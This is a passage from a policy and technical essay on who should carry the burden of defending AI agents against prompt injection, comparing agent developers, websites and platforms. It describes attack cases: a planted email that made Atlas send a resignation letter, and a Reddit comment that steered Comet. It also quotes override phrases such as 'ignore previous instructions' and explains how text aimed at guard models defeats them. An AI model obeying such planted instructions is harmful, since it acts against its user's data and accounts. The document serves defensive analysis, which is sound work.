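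Now suppose that the 1,000 largest platforms account for 70% of the honest-site loss, or $84m, and can stop 90% of it for $10m. If they add their defence to the developers', the effect on the total depends on which attacks they catch. The agents' own defences already stop 80% of the attacks on these platforms, leaving $16.8m of loss. If the two defences fail independently, the platforms prevent 90% of that, or about $15.1m, and the total falls to about $74.9m even after their $10m of spending. But if the platforms catch only attacks that the agents would have resisted anyway, the $10m saves nothing and the total rises to $90m.

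| Who defends | Spending | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Agent developers | $40m | $40m | $80m |
| A million honest sites | $100m | $92m | $192m |
| Developers and all honest sites, independent failures | $140m | $18.4m | $158.4m |
| Developers and 1,000 platforms, independent failures | $50m | $24.9m | $74.9m |
| Developers and 1,000 platforms, platforms catch only what agents resist | $50m | $40m | $90m |

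The platforms break even if they stop $10m of the $16.8m that gets past the agents, or about 60%. It is unclear whether they would, because their 90% success rate covers all injections, not just those that get past the agents. To find out, someone would have to run both defences on the same attacks and count the ones that get past both.

Defences are unlikely to be completely independent. If a platform and an agent both use detectors trained on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", both will catch crude attacks but miss politely worded ones. They are more likely to catch different attacks if they use different information. A platform can see that one account has posted the same hidden text 500 times, while an agent can see that a payment has nothing to do with the user's request. *Multiple Gatekeepers* raises the same issue in securities fraud, where one gatekeeper's ability to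 deter fraud may depend on the others. It recommends reforms that would compel gatekeepers to cooperate, because splitting the work between them can leave gaps.

The example also assumes that attackers don't move to other sites. If a third of the attacks that only the platforms stopped reappeared on the attackers' own sites and did the same damage there, the saving from the platforms' defence would fall from $15.1m to about $10.1m, barely more than its $10m cost. Even if the saving didn't fall, it would go mostly to the agents' users, while the platforms paid for the defence. The platforms would therefore have little reason to fund it without a legal duty, a payment or pressure from companies they depend on.

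## The case for placing the main burden on agent developers

Agent developers did not write the planted instructions, and nobody who wants them to carry the main burden needs to claim that they did. The argument is that they can do the most to prevent the harm and that it is fair to ask them to. It has four premises:

1. Agent developers choose the model, the form in which it reads pages, the tools it can use and the way the agent separates instructions from data.
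2. Only the agent's side knows what the user asked for.
3. One repair to an agent protects its users on every site, including sites that attackers run.
4. Developers profit from releasing an agent and choose when to release it.

### Developers choose how the agent is built

Khodayari and colleagues passed the injections they had collected to model developers, to the design-software company Canva and to the makers of two filtering products. They add that such steps don't replace the main remedy, because "ultimate responsibility lies with agent developers". They base this on the decisions listed in the first premise. They also mention the choice to strip a page's markup, which raised the success rate of injections in their own tests.

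The remark comes from their discussion of research ethics, and they do not defend it at length. Elsewhere they write that their results do not show either publishers or agent builders to be "uniquely justified or at fault". The two statements are compatible, because who is at fault in the dispute over automated access is a separate question from who can fix an agent. A website operator who hides an instruction to print random numbers may be behaving badly, but the agent's developer may still be the right party to make that instruction harmless.

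The choice of model matters. In the summarising test, the smallest models followed injections most often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul et al., 2025) tested agents on more realistic work, such as managing email. Injections diverted GPT-5 in 13% of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. A developer who chose GPT-5 over DeepSeek-R1 would have cut the risk by more than two thirds, but injections would still have diverted the agent in about one task in eight.

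"The developer" is often several companies, which is a problem for the premise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that software kits let outside developers build custom agents with their own tools. It also describes directories of vetted tools to which users and businesses can add their own. A model developer may not know that someone will connect its model to a mailbox. The company that makes the connection usually can't retrain the model, and a user who adds one more tool can undo both companies' precautions.

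Although this control is divided, almost all of it is on the agent's side, and a website operator makes none of these choices. Whoever combines a model, a harness and a mailbox can test the combination and decline to ship it. If a deployer with its own technical staff connects the mailbox later, the deployer has made that design decision and could reasonably carry the duty that goes with it. This is harder to say of a private user who clicks "connect", because the agent developer decided to offer the button. The premise therefore supports a duty on whoever assembles the agent, usually but not always the agent developer.

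### Only the agent's side has the user's request

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes an attack on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a language model to search for injections that would work on Atlas. The model put an email in a test user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while doing the task and sent the resignation letter.

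A mail service treats a resignation letter from a logged-in account as an ordinary message. A filter could have examined the attacker's email, but not the user's request, because the user had not made it yet. Only the harness had both the request for an out-of-office reply and the letter the agent was about to send, so only it could have compared them.

A developer who can see the user's request may still not know what the user wants. OpenAI advises users against instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for planted text to steer the agent. Few actions clearly fall outside such a request. The fake library page that Zscaler found exploited a similar weakness, since paying $3 for a licence key looked like part of fixing the error. The developer's advantage is therefore smallest against attacks that fit the task well.

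Even then, sites and network services have less information than the agent does. Developers can also do more than advise against vague requests. They could have the agent ask the user what "whatever action is needed" includes before it gets the power to send messages or spend money.

Unlike agents, websites know who wrote each passage. In the Comet demonstration, for example, Reddit's servers stored the planted text as a comment from a particular account. If sites marked third-party content in a standard way, agents could treat it with more suspicion. But Ye and colleagues found that a model may give more weight to a passage's style than to its label. The marks would be most useful to a harness that enforced limits whenever it detected them, and an agent developer would have to build that harness.

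Knowing what the user is doing also raises a privacy problem. David C recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reveal suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, so a run of failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. But an email agent's logs would then contain the user's mail. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy among unsolved research problems. A harness can immediately compare the user's request with the agent's action without anyone at the company reading either, so the privacy risk comes mainly from keeping records for later investigation.

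### One repair covers every site

OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent on attacks found by its automated attacker, then released that version to all Atlas users. The improvement applied on every page they visited, including those run by careless or hostile operators, and no website had to change.

Injections can stay on websites for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection. Many of the operators had planted the text themselves and had no reason to remove it.

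But there are many agents as well as many sites. Fortune (2025) reports that after Atlas launched in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate its agent. Brave warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Repairing an agent makes it safer on every site, but OpenAI's repair to Atlas did nothing for people using Comet. When Reddit deletes a hostile comment, it protects every agent that would have read it, though only on Reddit.

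One reason to start with the agents is that there are surely far fewer agent developers than websites. Many developers build on the same few models, so a better model can improve many agents at once. Some websites also belong to attackers, who will never remove the planted attacks, while the developer of a legitimate agent at least wants it to serve its user.

Relying on a few models has a drawback. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, warn that agents with similar models and training data are likely to react alike to the same input. They discuss this mainly as a danger to groups of interacting agents, for example when a false financial report makes many trading agents sell at once. Planted instructions carry a similar risk, because a page that deceives one agent may deceive others built on the same model. Repairing that model would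 protect many people, but an attacker could harm many of them first.

OpenAI describes a continuing cycle in which it finds new attacks, trains against them and expects attackers to adapt. Each agent therefore needs ongoing repairs, which cost more than a single fix and may be more than a small developer can afford.

### Developers profit and choose the release date

Profit alone is a weak basis for a duty, since forums and email providers also make money from the traffic that carries attacks. But agent developers also control when an agent goes on sale and what it can do at launch, whereas a site like Reddit could not have postponed the release of Perplexity's Comet browser.

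Developers often have warning of their agents' weaknesses. Trail of Bits found that Comet was vulnerable to injections before its launch, and Brave found much the same flaw afterwards. OpenAI had worked on defences long before it launched Atlas in October, but its December update responded to a class of attacks that its own testing had either found after the launch or found earlier without OpenAI fixing them in time. A later launch might have let OpenAI block more of these attacks before the public used the agent, though testing would never have found them all.

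A developer that delays a more powerful agent may lose customers to a faster rival. Eric Lawrence, the SmartScreen engineer who writes the blog text/plain, thinks AI companies are racing to give agents more power because each fears that a less cautious rival will win the market. He compares them to the United States at the end of the 1950s. In his telling, the Russians had four working intercontinental missiles, but the Americans had convinced themselves that the Russians had a thousand and built a thousand in response.

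Lawrence also explains why customers might not reward caution. An agent in a sealed environment, with no access to the user's data or logins, could do little damage, but it also could not book a restaurant table, order flowers and email the user's wife a calendar reminder. Customers who do not understand the risk will prefer an agent that can do these things.

Competition is a good explanation of why developers might not accept the burden voluntarily, but it is a poor reason to give the burden to someone else. If every competing developer had the same duty, a cautious one would be at less of a disadvantage. A duty on websites would not ease the competitive pressure and might increase it, because others would be paying for part of the protection that developers had left out. The argument from competition is stronger where a rule cannot cover some competitors, such as developers abroad or volunteers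 who publish an agent's code for anyone to run.

### A duty to solve an unsolved problem

Nobody yet knows how to build a generally useful agent that never obeys a planted instruction. David C doubts that developers will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If they are right, a duty to prevent every successful injection would either amount to a ban on such agents or go unmet.

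Neither David C nor OpenAI concludes that this excuses developers from acting. David C wants them to reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, using limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

OpenAI makes a similar point with the example of a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker. The employer cannot prevent every deception, so it limits its losses by using a separate system to cap the refunds that any customer can receive.

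A developer can also control what an agent may do after it has read a stranger's text. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party keeps only that party's privileges. Under this rule, Comet's agent would have had no more power after reading the Reddit comment than the commenter had, so it could not have opened the user's Gmail. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related proposal for higher-risk uses, which would bar any agent from combining the three things an attacker needs to get private data out: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

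Such limits rule out useful work. An agent that reads an event's web page, checks the user's calendar and emails the organiser needs all three abilities. Its developer could ask the user to approve the email, but the forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, leaving only the illusion of oversight. Otherwise the developer has to accept the risk or leave out the feature.

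The news site The Decoder concludes in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* that the only real way to manage the risk at present is to restrict agents, with fewer tools, stricter access and more human approval. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned people against giving agents tasks that involve high stakes or sensitive data. OpenAI similarly recommends that Atlas users run the agent in logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require their accounts. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on users to impose limits that developers could set by default.

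Developers can therefore meet a duty to limit an agent's powers or delay its release, but the duty needs a standard for how much risk may remain. OpenAI says it wants people to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". A regulator could test an agent against that goal only after making it measurable, for example by setting a maximum rate of successful attacks on tasks that involve money.

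Although no defense can stop every attack, websites are no better placed than agent developers to bear the main burden. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a website that filters for known phrases will miss some attacks. When it does, the website cannot control what the agent does with the user's accounts, but the agent's developer can limit those actions in advance.

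### Shared responsibility

Writers who take rival positions spread the duty more widely, or propose measures across the web in addition to whatever developers do. None of them puts the main duty on website operators or network services. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, calls agent security "a shared responsibility distributed across the value chain" and assigns a role to each party.

| Party | Its role, according to the Frontier Model Forum |
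|---|---|
| Developers of the underlying models | Anticipate how others will use the models, assess the risks, help others to add safeguards and keep working on defences against injection |
| Deployers | Isolate the agent, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate |
| Providers of tools and harnesses | Supply parts that developers and deployers can build into their agents |
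| Third parties, such as merchants and host sites | "May be able to detect an agent's scope of authority" |
| Users | Choose the agent's tasks and permissions |

The forum wants guidance to follow what each party controls. There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because it should avoid asking any party for something it can't do. A company that buys an agent can't retrain its model, for example, and the model's developer has no way to restrict the company's internal accounts.

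But the list does not settle who must act when another party has failed to. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent with access to their mailboxes, and a web page makes the agent leak a contract. The model developer can say that the company should have restricted the agent's access. The company can answer that the model should have resisted the page, and both can say that the host site should have removed the text. All three complaints could be fair, but the contract would still have leaked. Sharing the duty among all the parties can leave none of them specifically responsible for preventing such a leak.

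The forum also assigns roles unevenly. It calls the harness "a natural control point" for monitoring and enforcement, but its list gives harness providers no protective task. For host sites, the list mentions only something they might do. The practices it then describes concern the model, the system around it, the harness and the tools. A site that an agent only reads controls none of these. Despite the forum's broad language, nearly all its practical advice is for the agent's side.

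One party can carry the main burden even if others share the work. Deployers could have a duty to restrict access and users a duty not to ignore clear warnings, while the agent developer would still have to build an agent that is reasonably safe when deployers and users fail in those duties. The forum's account leaves out this duty of the developer. Its members sell models and agents, so they have an interest in naming many responsible parties. However, the brief is a preliminary overview of security practice, and the forum does not present it as a proposal for dividing legal duties.

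### Standards and reputations for the whole web

Franklin and colleagues call any content designed to manipulate or exploit a visiting agent an "agent trap". The term covers injections and subtler methods, such as filling a page with phrases like "the industry-standard solution" so that an agent's summary favours a product. They compare an agent on a hostile page to a self-driving car that meets a tampered road sign, and argue that the car must be able to reject the sign. The comparison supports a duty on developers, though people would also expect a road authority to replace the sign.

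They call technical defences "the primary line of protection". These include training the model, filtering what it reads and monitoring what it does. But they consider strengthening individual agents "likely insufficient in isolation", so they also propose measures for the wider web. Websites could use a common standard to declare which content they intend for AI systems. Reputation services could score sites by how often they have hosted malicious content, and agents could be required to cite their sources so that users can check them.

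A standard for declaring content would help honest sites communicate with agents, but attackers could make the same declaration, so an agent should not trust a passage more because the site's operator has marked it as suitable for AI. Reputation scores would help against sites that exist only to deceive, but only after someone had reported them. They would have done little to stop the comment in the Comet demonstration, because Reddit as a whole would probably have a good score.

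Some measures could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that host sites detect an agent's scope of authority, which would presumably require the agent to identify itself and reveal something about its permissions. Franklin and colleagues warn that if agents had to disclose their identity, hostile sites could serve them tailored instructions. The information that an honest shop could use to refuse a suspicious purchase could also help a dishonest one find agents that are able to pay.

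Khodayari and colleagues propose a different kind of standard, which would let publishers set machine-readable, enforceable rules for how automated visitors may use their content. Many operators plant injections to stop AI systems from copying their work, and a reliable way to refuse would remove that motive. Websites can already use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but agents based on language models do not consistently obey it. A new standard would have the same weakness unless agent developers made their agents comply.

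## What agent developers can do, and what still gets through

Agent developers can make an agent less likely to obey a planted instruction by training the model and screening pages. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that such defences usually lower an attack's chance of success without ruling out any class of attack, and argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. Developers therefore also need to limit the harm an agent can do, in ways that still work when an attack has fooled the model.

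### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions rank first, the user's request second, and text from a web page or tool last. During training, the developer gives the model examples in which these sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary while a web page contains an instruction to open the mailbox, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked source.

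This protection applies on every site the model visits. But the model has to recognise where a passage came from, and Ye and colleagues found that text written in a user's style can pass for the user's own. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *WebAgentGuard* that attack success rates were often above 80% even when agents had been trained against injections or warned about them in their standing instructions. That figure comes from a 2025 benchmark of older models. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained agent refuses, though this excludes any attacks it has not discovered.

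Training on more attacks does not always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found 7,132 working attacks with one and 4,282 with the other. They retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, an attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other copy. The test was small, but the larger collection also led to worse results in three of the four setups the team tried.

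The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. A developer that advertises thousands of blocked attacks may therefore have tested only a handful of methods. The team's system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Agents can otherwise learn to stop work whenever a text looks suspicious, which blocks the user's task along with the attack.

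### Guard models

A guard model is a second, usually smaller model that inspects what the agent reads. In WebAgentGuard, for example, the harness sends each page, as text and a screenshot, to the agent and the guard at the same time. The agent proposes an action while the guard decides whether to permit it. If the guard refuses, the harness asks the user, and if the user also refuses, the task ends. A small guard usually answers before the agent does, so the user does not have to wait for it.

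Chen and colleagues trained the guard on pages written by GPT-5, with instructions inserted into about half of them. On similar pages, the larger of its two versions caught 98.4% of injections. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, tested the guard on a wider range of real and simulated sites, where it caught 85.2%. A guard reads the same hostile page as the agent, so an attacker can try to deceive both. When the team added text aimed at the guard, such as a fake verdict that the page was harmless, detection fell to between 23% and 76%, depending on whether the text was in the page's code, the screenshot or both.

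WARD, the newer guard, was trained on about 177,000 examples, then on attacks aimed at guards, and finally against an attacking model that kept a record of which of its earlier attempts had failed. It caught every injection in the tests that had defeated WebAgentGuard. Over 7,605 steps of ordinary work by an agent, the larger version of WARD wrongly flagged about 19, while the larger version of WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged about 1,000.

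False alarms can make a guard useless even if it stops attacks. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Help Net Security reports that in one test PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of the users' tasks.

Even with WARD's low false-alarm rate, most alarms on the open web would be false. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. If an agent read that many pages and its guard wrongly flagged 0.25% of them, the user would see about 310 false alarms for one real injection. After dismissing that many, the user would probably dismiss the real one too. The true ratio may be better, because their search missed subtle attacks, and injections may be more common in places such as mailboxes.

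Guards that work in parallel also cannot compare the user's request with the agent's action, because they check the page before the agent has proposed one. That comparison is the main advantage of defending on the agent's side. A guard that waited for the proposed action could make the comparison, but it would slow the agent down.

### Limits that hold when the model fails

OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from a conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. When it finds some, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. This uses people's attention better than a warning on every suspicious page, because they are asked rarely and about a specific piece of data.

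Confirmation still depends on the user reading the question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice warnings and that frequent permission requests lead to less secure behaviour. The agent may also approve the request itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes injected page text that makes browser agents authorise access not mentioned in the user's task. The approval prompt therefore has to appear where only the user can operate it, such as in a window the agent cannot control.

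An agent can also work logged out. In the Comet attack, a logged-out agent would not have found the Perplexity account page or the code in Gmail. But many useful tasks need an account, and users may forget to switch back to logged-out mode afterwards. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the logged-in setting in Atlas's Agent Mode stays on once the user has chosen it. A developer could instead return the agent to logged-out mode after every task.

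For tasks that need an account, the developer can give the agent narrower credentials. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites a study that submitted the same model action twice, once with broad credentials and once with credentials limited to the task. The model's decision was identical, so only the credentials determined whether the action went through.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent. This rule also works whatever the model decides. If an agent reads strangers' pages but has no access to private data, an attacker can't use it to steal any, and if it can read a mailbox but can't contact anyone, it can't pass on what it finds.

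The rule is hard to apply to an email agent. A mailbox contains private data and text from strangers, so the agent has two of the three capabilities as soon as it opens the inbox. To satisfy the rule, it could draft replies but not send them. It also could not browse freely, because opening a web address is a form of communication. An attacker can get the agent to put a stolen code into an address, and the server receives the code when the agent opens that address. Developers can reduce this risk with a check like Safe Url or by comparing links with a public index.

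The rule is also limited to theft. An agent with no outside channel can still delete a user's files or repeat a false bank account number from a page. Developers need separate limits on deletion, payments and changes to account settings.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) so that untrusted text cannot change an agent's plan. Suppose a user asks an assistant to look in an email for the date of the next board meeting and send that date to Dana.

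1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts a date, looks up Dana's address in the user's contacts and sends her the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the date, a second model reads the email. This model has no tools and can return only the kind of value the program expects.
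4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The address came from the user's contacts, and the date came from someone else's email.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. One policy might allow messages only to addresses that the user or the contact list supplied.

A planted instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the program is already written, and it cannot replace Dana's address. It might still make the second model return the wrong date, which Dana would then receive from someone she trusts. CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the accuracy of the information in them.

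*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) explains why this design is hard to apply to web browsing. CaMeL works with tools whose purpose is clear. An email tool, for example, has separate fields for the recipient, subject and body. A browser agent has commands such as "click element 101", which might buy a product, reply to a review or reset a password, depending on the page. The agent also cannot plan every click before it has seen the site. To learn what a button does, the defence has to read the page, which may contain the attacker's text.

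### Prismata: removing parts of the page

Villa, Tan and their colleagues at Berkeley built Prismata to sit between the browser and the agent. In their example, a user asks her agent to order a bow tie, but an attacker has posted a product review containing instructions for the agent to reset the user's password.

1. A model that sees only Alice's request decides which kinds of content the task needs. The choices are text from the website operator, from users, from hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and from outside sources such as advertisers.
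2. A labelling model works through the page's structure from the outside in. At each element it sees only that element and the ones that enclose it. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything beneath as user content before reading any of it. No element can receive more trust than the one that encloses it.
3. For each button, link and form field, a model sees the request and the chain of elements leading to that control. It then decides whether the task requires the control. Eve's review is not in the chain that leads to the account settings, so it cannot influence the decision to disable them.
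4. Ordinary code applies the decisions. It removes content the task does not need, makes necessary untrusted content read-only and disables controls outside the task. If the two labelling steps disagree about a control, the stricter answer applies.

Prismata needs no changes to websites, but it relies on how they arrange their pages. Villa and Tan used language models to label 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 pages. Only 1,086 pieces (1.2%) contained a control that an agent could use, and in all but 94 of those cases a heading or similar cue came first. Ordinary links, which should not change anything on a well-built site, made up 79 of the 94. The other 15 are 0.017% of all the labelled pieces. These percentages describe ordinary pages, but an attacker who knew how Prismata worked could look for a site where the cue is missing.

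The main tests ran GPT-5.4-mini as the agent on WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as shops and forums. Each attack used a pop-up to lure the agent to a malicious site. The pop-ups included an offer of a shortcut, a false notice that the task was complete, and an order for the agent to ignore its instructions.

| Test | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task success without Prismata | Task success with Prismata |
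|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's completion rate by 3.3 percentage points. The agent completed fewer than a third of the tasks to begin with, so it lost about one in nine of its successes. In a comparison on 20 tasks, Prismata also raised the cost of running the models by 47% and multiplied the time spent on model requests by about 2.5, even with stored labels to avoid repeated work.

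An attack counted as successful when the agent interacted with the malicious content, for example by clicking a link, so the 85.5% does not measure how many users would have lost money or data. Because all the main attacks were pop-ups, the results are weaker evidence about a hostile review or message inside a page. Villa and Tan also ran a second benchmark, WASP, in which an injection tries to change the email address on the user's account. The injection succeeded only once in two sets of 21 runs without Prismata and never with it, too few successes to measure an improvement. In a further test, pop-ups adapted to Prismata failed on all 20 tasks.

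Prismata reads text, so it does not cover instructions inside images. It also does not stop attacks that stay within the task. If Alice asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, her agent has to read the reviews, and a fake one may lead it to buy Eve's product. Villa and Tan also assume that the website operator is honest. If Eve runs the site, she writes the headings and class names that the labels depend on. They also exclude links to other sites, but the Comet attack moved from Reddit to Perplexity and Gmail.

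### Agents that carry data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested whether browsers with built-in agents still keep sites apart as the same-origin policy requires. In January and February 2026 they examined seven: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet.

Many of the tests used a frame, a window inside a web page that displays content from another site. The same-origin policy prevents the page and the frame from reading each other. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read both when asked about the page. All four could also type into a page at the user's request, so a successful injection could make the agent copy text from one site into a form on the other. The more likely danger is that a hostile advertisement in a frame steals from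 the page around it, because modern browsers and websites usually keep secrets out of frames.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only in Atlas, where it worked in both directions. They had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, so their study does not measure how often injections succeed. In their basic test, the user's own prompt included an instruction to do what the page said. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete injection attack. The study shows that in these four browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injections.

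Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could even read passwords that the browser displayed as dots. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on past chats about other sites. A fake bank page might therefore leave a false phone number in the agent's memory without using any planted instruction, and the agent might repeat the number weeks later when the user asks how to call the bank.

Firefox AI Mode was much more restricted. When the user clicked a button for a summary, the browser sent the model a fixed prompt with the page's main text. The model received nothing from frames and could not act on the page, so no wording on the page could make it fill in a form. These restrictions also kept it from doing most of the work people want an agent to do.

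Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports similar failures of separation and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest using a separate agent for each site, or tracking where data came from and limiting where it can go. *SPIDES* (2026) applies this kind of tracking, called information-flow control, to browser agents. But many useful tasks require an agent to work across several sites. Google limits Chrome's agent to sites related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how it decides which sites are related or whether a hostile page can influence the decision.

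### Reading a developer's test results

Developers report tests of new models in safety documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its card for later models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both include prompt injection tests. Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the product's other safeguards were on. Testing the model alone may overstate the risk to people who use it in a well-protected product, while testing with every safeguard on may understate the risk to customers of another company that runs the same model with weaker safeguards.

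The results can also go out of date quickly as new models come out. OpenAI's *Release* page lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An agent developer who switches to a new model has to repeat the tests, because the earlier rate was measured on the old one.

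A rate of zero means only that the attacks in that test failed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, other tests had recorded no successes against a model that attackers could still deceive. However, PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, and a benchmark built to produce successful attacks cannot measure how common they are in daily use.

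A rate measured on an obviously artificial site might not hold on the real web, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites on which the company tests Chrome's agent. For this reason, a proxy makes each copy appear at the real site's address.

### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try again easily. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

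| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

At Prismata's average rate of 0.7%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to attack, and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time, for an average of 1%. After 100 attempts per task, attackers would have broken 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% if every task had the same 1% rate, because repetition doesn't help against the immune tasks.

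PIPETTE may show this effect. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 250 independent attempts would be about 71%. But automated attackers that rewrote their injections around 250 times broke at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, even though the researchers had chosen those tasks because an unprotected model failed on them. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks and tasks, but it suggests that the remaining weaknesses were in a few tasks and that the rest resisted repeated attempts.

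Attackers who learn from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Cao and colleagues gave an attacking model WARD's earlier responses to learn from. Its success rate was close to zero after five attempts per case, but after ten it had got past WARD in 3.1% of cases in one test and 5.6% in another. If the attempts had been independent, the rate could at most have doubled between the fifth and the tenth, so reaching 5.6% would have required a rate of nearly 3% after five. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) likewise uses a model that repeatedly revises a page's text to make an agent carry data between sites. A developer that tests only a fixed list of attacks will miss this kind of improvement.

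An attacker can also target many people once instead of one person many times. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents use the same model and respond in the same way, the page may deceive either none of them or all 10,000. An average rate doesn't show this risk, so developers also need a way to stop an agent quickly after the first reports.

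### What a developer can guarantee

A developer can guarantee a limit if ordinary code enforces it without relying on a model's judgement. An agent without a login to the user's mailbox cannot read the user's mail there. If the payment service refuses anything over $50, no injection can make the agent spend $500 in one purchase, but the developer also needs a daily limit to prevent ten purchases of $50. A harness can restrict email to the user's contacts and keep the approval button where the agent cannot press it. These guarantees hold only if the code is correct and the developer has accounted for every way the agent can send data out, including in the web addresses it requests.

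Prismata's guarantee is weaker because its code reliably enforces the labels, but a model chooses them. Villa and Tan compared the labels with an expert's on 20 pages. With the most cautious model, the expert would have excluded about 1.3% of the elements that Prismata let through. Most of these mistakes may be harmless, but one could expose the button an attacker wants. CaMeL's guarantee is firmer where the tools have clear meanings and the planning model sees no untrusted text.

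Developers can only make other failures rarer. An agent that has to read reviews may rely on a fake one, an agent summarizing a page may repeat a planted lie, and a user may approve a payment without reading the details. Better training and guard models reduce these risks, but nobody has shown that either can remove them.

A duty on developers should therefore treat the two kinds of protection differently. A regulator could require fixed limits on payments, recipients and account access, and check that they are in place. For failures that developers can only make rarer, the regulator could set a maximum success rate for attacks, but it would have to specify how many attempts adaptive attackers get and retest whenever the model changes.

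## What website operators can do

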